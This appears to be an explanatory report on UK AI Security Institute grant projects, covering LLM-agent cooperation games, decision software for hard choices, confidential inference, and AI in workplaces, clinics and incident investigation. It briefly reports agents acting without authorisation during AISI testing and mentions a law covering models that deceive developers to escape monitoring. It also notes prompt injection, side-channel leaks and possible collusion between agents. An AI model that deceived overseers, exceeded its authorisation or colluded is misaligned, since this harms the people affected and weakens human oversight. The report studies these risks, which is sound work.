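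At King's College London, Du's team has studied what happens when agents fail to cooperate. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed up to 256 agents in games where each player's interest conflicts with the group's. In one game, each player either keeps 1 unit or pays it into a common fund, which is doubled and shared equally among all the players. If everyone pays in, everyone gets 2, and if nobody does, everyone keeps 1. But a player gets back only 0.5 of the unit they pay in when the group has four players, and about 0.03 when it has 64. The other games involve preventing a disaster, which requires half the players to contribute, and harvesting a shared resource that can run out.

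The team asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies in plain language, some selfish and some for the collective good, and then turn each one into code. The 9,216 resulting programs take little compute to run in large groups, and a developer can read them before using them. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many group members had cooperated in the previous round.

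Some models' strategies produced much better results for the group than other models' strategies did. The team then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users earning more. In the larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and the players' total reward settled at a low level.

The figure of 0.03 shows that this is partly arithmetic. The team also told the models whether to be selfish, so only the spread of selfishness arose without instruction. The study is also limited because it measures success by the players' total reward and includes no outsiders. By that measure, the two shops do best when both charge the high price, so a good score could reflect useful cooperation or collusion.

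The paper is probably an output of Du's grant, since it closely matches the grant's title. The team has released its test software. Du's earlier paper on the subject, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (January 2025), lists other funders.

### Hard choices and parity

Hawes and Chang's project is building AI decision-support software meant to recognise hard choices. Hawes told the University of Oxford that people increasingly consult AI about life-changing choices, but that these systems do not engage with the nuances of such questions.

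Its central idea comes from Chang, a philosopher in Oxford's law faculty. In her 2002 article *The Possibility of Parity*, she argued that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such options "on a par".

Suppose a patient must choose between an operation that offers a longer life but destroys the voice, and a drug that preserves the voice but offers fewer years. After careful thought, the patient judges that neither is better. The patient then learns that the operation offers one more week of life, but still does not think it is better than the drug. If the original options had been equal, any small improvement to the operation would have made it the better choice, so they were not equal. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

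The argument leaves open the possibility that the options cannot be compared at all, which Chang argues against separately. A much worse drug might preserve the voice but offer only a day of life. The operation is clearly better than that drug, so the two can be compared. The drug could then be improved one day at a time until it matches the original drug. Chang holds that no single extra day could make comparable options incomparable.

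Software that gives each option a single score cannot represent parity. If neither option is better, both must have the same score, say 70. The improved operation must score more than the original, say 70.1, so it also scores more than the drug. The software would then recommend the operation because of a one-week difference that did not settle the choice for the patient. Different numbers would not help, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

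One way to avoid this is to score the options under several weightings of lifespan against speech, and to call one option better only if it scores higher under all of them. The improved operation would then count as better than the original but not better than the drug. This matches the patient's judgements, but it does not show whether the options are on a par, impossible to compare or just hard to judge.

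The standard objection is that such cases involve only uncertainty or vagueness. Perhaps one option is better and the patient cannot tell which, or perhaps "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so that it is indeterminate which option is better. The philosopher John Broome has defended a view of the second kind. Chang responds to the uncertainty objection by arguing that the same pattern can appear even when you are in a good position to know the answer, such as whether coffee or tea tastes better to you. She also argues that hard choices differ from vague cases, because an arbitrary ruling is a good way to decide whether a borderline man counts as bald, but tossing a coin between two hard options seems to leave something unresolved.

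The dispute affects how the software should behave. If the patient is uncertain, the software should help them find more information. If the options are on a par, more information may not show that one is better, so the software should set out what each offers and leave the decision to the patient. It is hard to tell which situation the patient is in.

### Running a model on someone else's hardware

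C3Infer is about inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request. According to its full title, the project aims to make inference compartmentalised, confidential and certified. The UK AI Security Institute published little beyond that title, so the explanation below uses the usual meanings of those terms.

A hospital might send patient notes to a model that one company owns and another runs in its data centre. The hospital does not want the data centre's operator to read the notes, and the model's owner does not want the operator to copy the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Encryption can protect both in storage and in transit. But an ordinary processor has to decrypt them before it can use them, and an operator with enough access can then read them.

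Confidential inference closes this gap. Its goal, as described in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), is to keep both the user's input and the model's weights hidden from the hosting infrastructure. The usual method is a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites measurements showing that this slows Nvidia's H100 chip by 4 to 8%. Computing on data that stays encrypted throughout would need roughly 100 to 10,000 times the resources of ordinary computing. Both C3Infer leads co-wrote the survey, but it credits a different UKRI award, not the C3Infer grant.

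**Compartmentalised** software runs in separate, isolated parts, so an attacker who breaks into one does not gain access to everything. For example, the part that handles incoming requests does not need access to the hospital's encryption keys. Protecting only the most sensitive parts also leaves less code to trust. However, data must move between the parts, and between the main processor and the graphics chip, and each of those paths needs protection too.

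**Certified** most likely refers to remote attestation, which lets the hospital check what software the system is running. The hardware produces a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and the hospital sends notes only if this matches the fingerprint of the version it has approved. A match establishes which code is running, but not that the code is free of flaws or that the model's answers are correct. "Certified" could also mean that the team plans to prove mathematically that the code meets its specification.

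Even with all three properties, some information can leak through side channels, such as the computation's timing or pattern of memory use. Forough and colleagues note that researchers have not yet studied these leaks systematically for language models in protected hardware. C3Infer's approach also would not by itself stop the prompt injections that Bibi's team studied, because those instructions arrive in material the agent is supposed to read.

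## Projects on workplaces, public services and high-risk sectors

The other ten projects deal with AI in specific settings, such as council offices, hospitals, courts and offshore wind farms. AISI did not publish individual award values for these either. King's College London's *King's scientists receive government funding to enable smooth transition* (2025) gives a combined figure of up to £400,000 for the university's two projects, which is simply double the per-project ceiling.

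| Project | Leads | Organisations | Award | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work for AI Safety (WAIS) | Gina Neff | Queen Mary University of London | up to £200,000 | none found in a limited search |
| Guiding the boots on the ground | Brian Sheil, Jennifer Schooling, Maya Indira Ganesh | University of Cambridge, Anglia Ruskin University | up to £200,000 | conference (probable) |
| Evolving Human-AI Competencies | Caitlin Bentley, Gordon Meadow, David Wavell | King's College London, Seabot Maritime, Frontier Robotics | up to £200,000 | training simulator (credited to the grant in the trade press) |
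| Building a learning infrastructure for systemic AI safety | Carl Macrae | University of Nottingham | up to £200,000 | none found in several searches |
| CLIO: Clinical LLM Integration and Oversight | Haris Shuaib | Newton's Tree | up to £200,000 | none found in a limited search |
| Safe Artificial Intelligence for High Hazard Environments (SAFEHAZ) | Martin Thomson, Richard Waine | Health and Safety Executive Science and Research Centre, Emlyn Square | up to £200,000 | not assessed |
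| The use of Agentic AI in Judicial Decision-Making | John Keers, Jun Liu, Niall McCarroll | Ulster University | up to £200,000 | not assessed |
| Artificial intelligence Enabled Guide for Investment Strategies (AEGIS) | Alexander Serb, Themis Prodromakis | University of Edinburgh | up to £200,000 | not assessed |
| Systemic Risk of Using AI-Generated Synthetic Data in Autonomous Vehicle Development | Qian Lu, Vasile Palade, Huw Davis | Coventry University | up to £200,000 | not assessed |
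| BRA(AI)N: Building Resilience and Accountability in Artificial Intelligence Navigation | Farhana Ferdousi Liza, Shoaib Ahmed, Katherine Deane | University of East Anglia, University of Sussex Business School | up to £200,000 | not assessed |

### Keeping robot operators in practice

Underwater robots inspect offshore wind farms, oil and gas installations and undersea cables while their operators watch from the shore. As software takes over the steering, operators get less practice, but they still have to take control when something goes wrong. Bentley's team at King's and its two partner companies have built a simulator in which operators can practise taking control.

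Another company, GRi Simulations, supplied its existing marine simulator and set it up to reproduce a wind farm inspection, according to Marine Technology News' *SeaBot Maritime, GRi Simulations, Frontier Robotics Deliver Human-AI Autonomous Training Platform* (2026). The trainee's vehicle is a remotely operated robot on a cable. The software places corrosion, marine growth, damaged anodes and cable defects at random over the turbine foundations, so no two missions are identical. Users can also change the current, water murkiness and sonar noise.

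Frontier Robotics connected its own navigation software, which works out the robot's position, follows a planned route and avoids obstacles. A training session can then include a failing autopilot or a broken camera. An offshore mission often costs more than £100,000, so few companies would want to stage such failures at sea.

The announcements describe what the simulator can do but give no results from trainees. The project's central idea is that simulated emergencies preserve skill. A fair test would involve operators who spend most of their time monitoring, with regular simulator sessions for only some of them and a later comparison of how they all handle an unexpected failure. The failure should be unexpected because people in an emergency exercise already know that something will break. The team had considered this, and its talk at a 2025 shipping conference, listed in Electric & Hybrid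 Marine World Expo's *Augmenting human capabilities in the era of autonomous shipping* (2025), was to explore the effect of simulated training for unexpected failures.

The project also aims to bring new people into the industry. Traditional training takes up to ten years, and the new jobs in maritime autonomy have no formal qualifications, according to King's College London's *Global spotlight on King's AI expertise at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bentley's team hopes that simulation will shorten training and open remote work to people the industry has excluded from jobs at sea.

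This aim needs separate evidence because a newcomer who trains mainly as a supervisor may never acquire the skills that an experienced pilot already has and needs to preserve. Shorter training could widen access to the work, but it could also produce operators who cannot take over in an emergency, which is the project's concern.

Seabot is turning the platform into commercial training courses. It is unclear how the grant's open-source rule applies here, since GRi's simulator runs on a proprietary physics engine and Marine Technology News mentions no open release. The rule may cover only software the team wrote with the grant.

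### Guidance that councils can use

Local councils in England are also starting to rely on AI, including for decisions about how towns develop. The UK government published around 50 guidelines, frameworks and policy documents on the ethical use of AI in the public sector between 2018 and 2024, according to the University of Cambridge's *Advancing ethically informed socio-technical safety of AI systems in the public sector*. Kwadwo Oti-Sarpong, a researcher on the Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin project, says these documents are useful in principle but do not explain how to apply their principles.

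For example, suppose a planning officer asks a language model to summarise two hundred letters objecting to a housing scheme. A principle of transparency does not settle whether the officer must tell the objectors that a model was used, who should check the summary against the letters, or what happens if the summary leaves out a valid objection.

The team planned to analyse the existing documents, find out whether councils know about them and consider them relevant to urban planning, and study cases in which councils use generative AI for that work. It would then write a governance framework. Finding out whether councils know about the documents may be the most useful part, because if planning officers have not read the fifty that exist, the team needs to know why before it writes its own.

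Two of the three project leads, Schooling and Ganesh, helped organise a conference in Cambridge on 19 November 2025. Speakers discussed how English local government turns AI ethics into duties and procedures, and participants worked through a social care scenario, according to the Cambridge Centre for Smart Infrastructure and Construction's *AI on the Frontline*. The centre's account does not credit the grant, and a Cambridge University fund also supports the team's work on AI in the public sector, so the conference is only a probable output of the grant. Its conclusions, such as the need for clear guidance and continuous monitoring, are too general to help a council decide what to change. The promised framework would be a much better measure of the project.

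### Workers who notice faults

Neff's project studies how staff can identify and respond to the risks of AI at work. Its postdoctoral researcher works with union leaders through the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, to design ways to monitor those risks, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Claudine Tinsman*. The team plans to turn the results into guidance for front-line workplaces. AISI's summary of the portfolio also mentions AI risk training for union workers.

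The TUC (2026) argues that workers can spot errors and unreliable tools because they understand daily tasks in a way that boards and technology suppliers do not. It also says employers routinely exclude workers from decisions about technology. Unions have an interest in making this argument, but the claim that workers can spot errors has some independent support. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. Those people were not necessarily front-line staff, so the figure mainly shows how much automated monitoring misses.

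Aviation offers a closer comparison. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a study of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife in the United States, which estimated that the federal regulator's reporting systems captured 91% of them. Air traffic staff made a modest contribution. They supplied 7% of the reports, covering collisions that others had missed, and added information to another 7% that others had recorded less fully.

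### Learning from AI incidents

Macrae's project aimed to develop processes for investigating systemic AI safety incidents and learning from them. Clark writes in *THIS Institute appoints Professor Carl Macrae to lead research on AI* that Macrae has studied safety in aviation and healthcare and helped create England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch.

*From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2021) proposed air crash investigators as the model for AI several years before the grant. "Tin kickers" are investigators who pick through wreckage. Their method has developed since the first independent air crash investigation in 1912.

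After a plane crash, an agency separate from both the airline and the regulator investigates. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. The investigators question everyone involved. People talk freely because nobody can base a prosecution on the investigators' conclusions, according to BCS's *What IT can learn from aviation safety*.

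The investigators then look for causes at every level, from a faulty part to a weak regulation. If a pilot did something that now looks foolish, they ask why it made sense at the time. They consult the companies and other parties but keep the final say over the findings and recommendations. Finally, they publish them so that competing airlines can learn from the accident.

Aviation also collects reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. These can reveal a hazard before anyone dies. The US regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of staff, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

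Macrae contrasts this approach with finding a culprit and punishing them. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver, while federal investigators examined the wider system, including how the car perceived its surroundings. Uber responded to the investigation by promising a safety management system for its test vehicles within five years. After a fatal crash in 2016, Tesla did not acknowledge the investigators' recommendations. Macrae takes these cases as evidence that AI urgently needs such investigations, but they are also evidence that good investigations achieve little if companies can ignore them.

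Applying the method to AI would require several changes, starting with how an investigation begins. A plane crash is hard to miss, but an AI failure may be small and scattered. For example, a medical transcription tool might occasionally drop the word "not" from a patient's notes. A hundred hospitals might each notice and correct one mistake without seeing the pattern. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm spread across many deployments of one model counts as one incident or many.

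For failures like this, pesticide incident reporting may be a better model than plane crash reporting. Pesticides can harm both the people who spray them and those who eat the food, so American farm workers, doctors, laboratories, poison control centres and state governments all take part in reporting. Wei and Heim suggest that AI's many uses and long supply chains may justify a similarly wide network. Investigators would still have to explain the patterns in the reports.

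AI also has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, Sidhu and colleagues report, and the main laws mostly leave them out. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred, such as a death or a serious disruption of infrastructure, and sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days. California's SB 53 covers one kind of event even if no harm has occurred, in which an advanced model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and so raises the risk of catastrophe. Neither law would require a report if a doctor caught the missing "not" before it caused harm.

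Investigators also need evidence. Aircraft carry flight recorders, but the records of an AI failure may be split between the model's developer, a cloud provider and the organisation using it. Investigators might need the user's instructions, an agent's actions and permissions, and the names of those who approved changes to the system. Keeping these records creates a privacy problem, since logs of medical or legal conversations contain highly confidential information.

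Public databases alone cannot fill the gap. The best known, the AI Incident Database, accepts reports from the public. Wei and Heim write that it and similar projects lack industry support and often lack the information needed to learn from incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that they have none of aviation's systems for investigating incidents. The database's founder has written that the effort is probably at an impasse unless companies' legal and engineering departments work together more closely.

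Lawyers have good reason to be cautious, because an honest account of a failure can help someone sue. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both teach lessons and hold companies responsible, since the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports. But a system that never assigns blame does nothing for the people a company has harmed. They suggest a separate system for each purpose, which seems right, though it depends on keeping confidential reports out of enforcement.

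Independence may be just as hard to arrange. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that AI agents acted without authorisation against real people and organisations during AISI's testing, and that AISI investigated this itself.

Macrae's project could help with all of these problems, but it has no traceable publication so far. His most relevant study from before the grants, *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024), used 40 interviews with people who develop, manage or regulate healthcare AI. It grouped the sources of risk as structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning what people know) and cultural. Macrae has since joined THIS Institute in Cambridge to lead research on AI in healthcare, where the grant's questions remain directly relevant.

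### Language models in clinics

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a structured review for AI errors and near misses in medicine. Clinicians would preserve the facts of the case, work out how the tool and its user failed together, and make someone responsible for the remedy. The proposal is not connected to the grants, and Mui and colleagues leave future research to establish whether such reviews prevent repeat failures.

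CLIO would operate at an earlier stage, by overseeing the language models that clinicians use. Newton's Tree makes a platform on which hospitals can deploy, monitor and manage several AI tools, according to the NHS Innovation Accelerator's *Newton's Tree*. Francesca Tabor's *The Intelligence Layer*, a third-party source, gives the most specific account of the project. It describes CLIO as a safety assessment of ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical notes. A scribe could leave out an allergy or record a symptom the patient never mentioned, and the next doctor might act on the error.

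Testing the model before a hospital buys it would catch only some of these problems. In its call for applications, the UK AI Security Institute noted that existing medical and legal benchmarks measured models' capabilities, but that data was lacking on how people used and relied on them. Shuaib similarly told the Coalition for Health AI, in its *Member Spotlight* (2026), that the market's emphasis had moved from evaluating AI to operating it, because hospitals now have to answer for how their systems behave in use.

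His company's experience gives it a practical advantage in studying this, but the company also has a commercial interest in finding that hospitals need continuous monitoring. Published error rates for scribes with and without CLIO's oversight would let outsiders judge its value.

### Industrial sites, courts, finance and transport

The UK AI Security Institute published only titles and broad themes for the remaining five projects. Four of the titles make the project's setting clear, but the failures described here are examples of what each project might address.

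**SAFEHAZ** concerns AI in high-hazard environments, which usually means places such as chemical plants, where a wrong reading or a badly timed automatic action could cause an explosion or a toxic leak. One of its two partners is the science centre of the national workplace safety regulator, so any guidance it produces could be put into practice unusually quickly.

**The Ulster project** studies AI agents in judicial decision-making. An agent that finds precedents, summarises evidence and drafts a ruling could carry an early mistake through every later step. The call for applications also raised the question of who is accountable for a decision a judge makes with AI.

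**AEGIS** is, according to its title, an AI-enabled guide for investment strategies. That sounds more like a tool for investors than a safety measure, but such a tool could create a systemic risk if many investors followed the same advice and sold at once. AISI named coordinated failure among the financial dangers in its call.

**The Coventry project** examines the use of AI-generated data to develop self-driving vehicles. If the software that generates training scenes depicts pedestrians in snow inaccurately, cars from several manufacturers could have the same difficulty detecting them. Tests that use scenes from the same software might not reveal the problem.

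The title of **BRA(AI)N** mentions resilience and accountability but no sector. It may be the education project, because AISI's summary of the portfolio lists education among the high-stakes fields and no other project title fits that field. This is weak evidence, since two projects can share a sector and a summary of themes may not match the titles exactly.
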